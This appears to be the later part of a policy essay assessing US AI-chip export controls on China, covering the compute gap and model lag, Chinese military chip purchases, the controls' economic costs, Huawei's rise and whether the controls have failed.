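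In Rhodium's numbers, Chinese production affects the American lead in 2030 about as much as American policy does. The main question is whether the policy itself changes Chinese production. If enforcement drove Chinese chipmakers from the weak case to the strong one, the American lead would be fivefold, the same as under a transactional policy with weak Chinese production. So even on the assumption least favourable to it, enforcement would do no worse than a transactional policy. However, the numbers leave out Chinese retaliation over rare earths and any further help that lost sales would give Huawei outside China.

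### Why the models are so close

Raschka calculates from benchmarks that the Chinese open model Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months behind the best closed models publicly available in early December 2026. Wang puts the American laboratories six to nine months ahead. Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months between open and closed models in cybersecurity in October. Stanford researchers reported earlier in the year that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent, according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. A difference in scores is hard to convert into time, however.

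Raschka's figure is probably at the low end, because American laboratories have stronger models that they haven't released. Chinese laboratories may also hold some back, though those that depend on open releases have less reason to.

How can a country with a seventh of the computing be only months behind? Part of the answer is arithmetic. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used for the largest training runs was growing about 4.5-fold a year, and that better methods were cutting the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 2.8 a year. Together, these make the leading models' effective computing grow about 12.7-fold annually. A follower that knows the same methods but has less computing then trails by:

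lag in months = 12 × log(compute gap) ÷ log(12.7)

| Compute gap | Lag |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 5 months |
| 7 times | 9 months |
| 12 times | 12 months |
| 17 times | 13 months |

This estimate is rough because it uses growth rates from before 2025 and assumes that both sides put the same share of their chips into their best model. But it shows that there was no reason to expect a sevenfold gap to hold Chinese models back by several years, since even Rhodium's largest gap amounts to a delay of little more than a year.

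Chinese laboratories have done somewhat better than the formula, and there are several likely reasons. They learn from published research and from the answers of American models, and they can concentrate their chips on a few important runs. A single run needs only a small part of a country's computing. At the efficiency DeepSeek achieved with its H800s, Horinger's 81,000 H100 equivalents could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about six weeks. (Ascends would probably take longer, given their weaker software.)

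The rest of a country's computing goes into experiments and into serving users. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* argued in May 2025 that China would probably match American models that year, but that the United States would still have the advantage because it could run many more copies of its models. Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that meeting customers' demands used up most of his team's computing, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research on its next models.

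Releasing models openly partly gets around the shortage of chips. When a company in Ohio runs Alibaba's Qwen on a rented American server, Alibaba gains a user without using its own chips. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, complains that American infrastructure gives Chinese models a platform to spread. Alibaba earns little from such use, so it gains more influence than revenue.

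### What the Chinese military buys

The official reason for the controls was military, but there is little evidence of their military effect. In *Silicon Twist* (2022), Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu at CSET studied 24 Chinese military contracts from 2020. They could identify 97 AI chips, nearly all American designs that the buyers had obtained through Chinese middlemen. They found no orders for high-end Chinese AI chips.

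The controls don't seem to have ended these purchases. Reuters reported in January 2024 that military units, universities and state institutes had continued to buy restricted Nvidia chips, usually a handful at a time. One army unit in Wuxi had sought three A100s and an H100. In October 2025, Reuters reported that it had found 35 recent patent applications mentioning the A100 and 15 mentioning Huawei's Ascend from the National University of Defense Technology and other universities with military ties. Nvidia responded that small numbers of old, second-hand chips enabled nothing new.

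Public records leave out secret purchases, which could be much larger. But if military demand is anywhere near what the tenders suggest, no realistic export control can keep the Chinese military from getting the chips it needs. Horinger alone has more than 100,000 Ascend chips, and in a shortage the state can supply the military first, so civilian companies would run short long before the military did.

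Many weapons need hardly any computing in any case. In June 2025 Ukrainian intelligence described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that finds its own targets with a small Nvidia Jetson module. Modules of that type have a TPP of a few hundred, well below the 1,600 at which the American limits begin. Nuclear simulation is less demanding than its reputation suggests, too. ASCI Red, which the United States built to simulate warheads, was the world's fastest computer in 1997 at a little over one teraflops. A single H100 is rated at 34 for the same kind of arithmetic. (Weapons laboratories now use far larger machines, so more computing must be worth something to them.)

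Large clusters matter for a different kind of military work, such as analysing intelligence, planning operations and finding software flaws with advanced models. Chinese forces seem to use civilian models like DeepSeek's for this. The controls can therefore hold them back by delaying the models, so far by some months, and by limiting how many copies China can run. The limit on copies would matter more in a war fought partly by thousands of AI agents, but nobody has yet measured it.

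### What the controls have cost

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by Crosignani and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examines what happened to American suppliers after Washington restricted their Chinese customers. The suppliers lost about $130 billion of market value in total, an average of $857 million each, and afterwards their profits, employment and bank loans fell. They also dropped Chinese customers that no control covered. The researchers found no sign that the suppliers made up for the lost customers with new ones in the United States or allied countries.

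The study covers the years before the AI boom had its full effect, and Nvidia has since found other buyers for nearly everything it can make. Toolmakers' losses have also been smaller than they feared. Lam Research predicted in October 2022 that the new rules would cost it $2 billion to $2.5 billion in sales the next year, but Chinese chipmakers spent far more with the big toolmakers in 2024 than in 2022. But the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank sceptical of broad controls, estimated in 2025 that losing the Chinese market entirely would cost American chip companies $77 billion in first-year sales and cut their research spending by about a quarter.

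China has paid as well. Its national chip fund raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, about $95 billion in all. Only the third round came after the 2022 controls, but it was as large as the first two together. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that local governments were also cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips, because those chips use more power to do the same work.

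Buyers also pay more for the same amount of computation. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, which makes arithmetic on the Ascend about 3.4 times as expensive. The two chips cost the same per unit of memory speed, so the Ascend's cost disadvantage is large for training but small for much of text generation.

### Did the controls cause self-reliance?

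Chinese accounts often say that the controls have helped Huawei. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026) traces this to May 2019, when Huawei's addition to the US Entity List showed Chinese technology companies how suddenly they could lose a chip or an operating system. Epoch AI describes how the controls could help Huawei further. Nvidia's software became good because the leading laboratories pushed it to its limits and reported what broke. If shortage forces DeepSeek and others onto Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei gets the same testing and feedback. The code DeepSeek published in December is an early example of such work by a Chinese laboratory.

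The best evidence against the claim is that most 2025 Ascend chips contained logic dies from TSMC or memory from South Korea, so the output cited as proof of self-reliance was largely imported. Where Chinese substitutes exist, their makers had often started work on them before the relevant control. In May 2024, seven months before Washington restricted HBM, Reuters reported that the memory maker CXMT had produced samples of it.

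The controls gave Chinese suppliers customers and probably sped up software development by years. There is much less evidence that they sped up the hard parts, HBM and lithography, where Beijing was already spending heavily. The Institute for Progress points out that Huawei had no plans for a chip matching the H200 before the end of 2027.

### Did the controls fail?

Those who think the controls have failed can point to China's models. Chinese laboratories are only months behind the frontier, they lead the world in open releases, and one of them now serves its customers on Huawei's chips. If the controls were meant to keep China from building advanced AI, they haven't done so.

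The strongest defense of the controls is that China still produces little computing power of its own. Four years after the first rules, Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, produces less than 4 percent as much as Nvidia, and a good part of that depends on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or obtained illegally. Much of the computing that Chinese companies used to catch up was American, and they got it through gaps that Washington had left open. Their models are therefore better evidence of how leaky the controls were than of what tight controls would do. Defenders can overuse this argument, though, because the controls themselves provoke smuggling, renting and stockpiling, and an assessment of the policy has to include how much these weaken it.

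The next year should provide better evidence of the controls' effect than the last four. In November 2026 Washington moved against rented chips, and American laboratories were already working to stop distillation. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed 2026) reports that the Chinese lag could grow to as much as nine months. If it does, there will be much stronger evidence that the controls caused it than there has been for any effect on the models so far. If Chinese laboratories are still three months behind at the end of 2027, and renting and smuggling have actually been cut back, it will be hard to argue that more computing would have made much difference to their best models.
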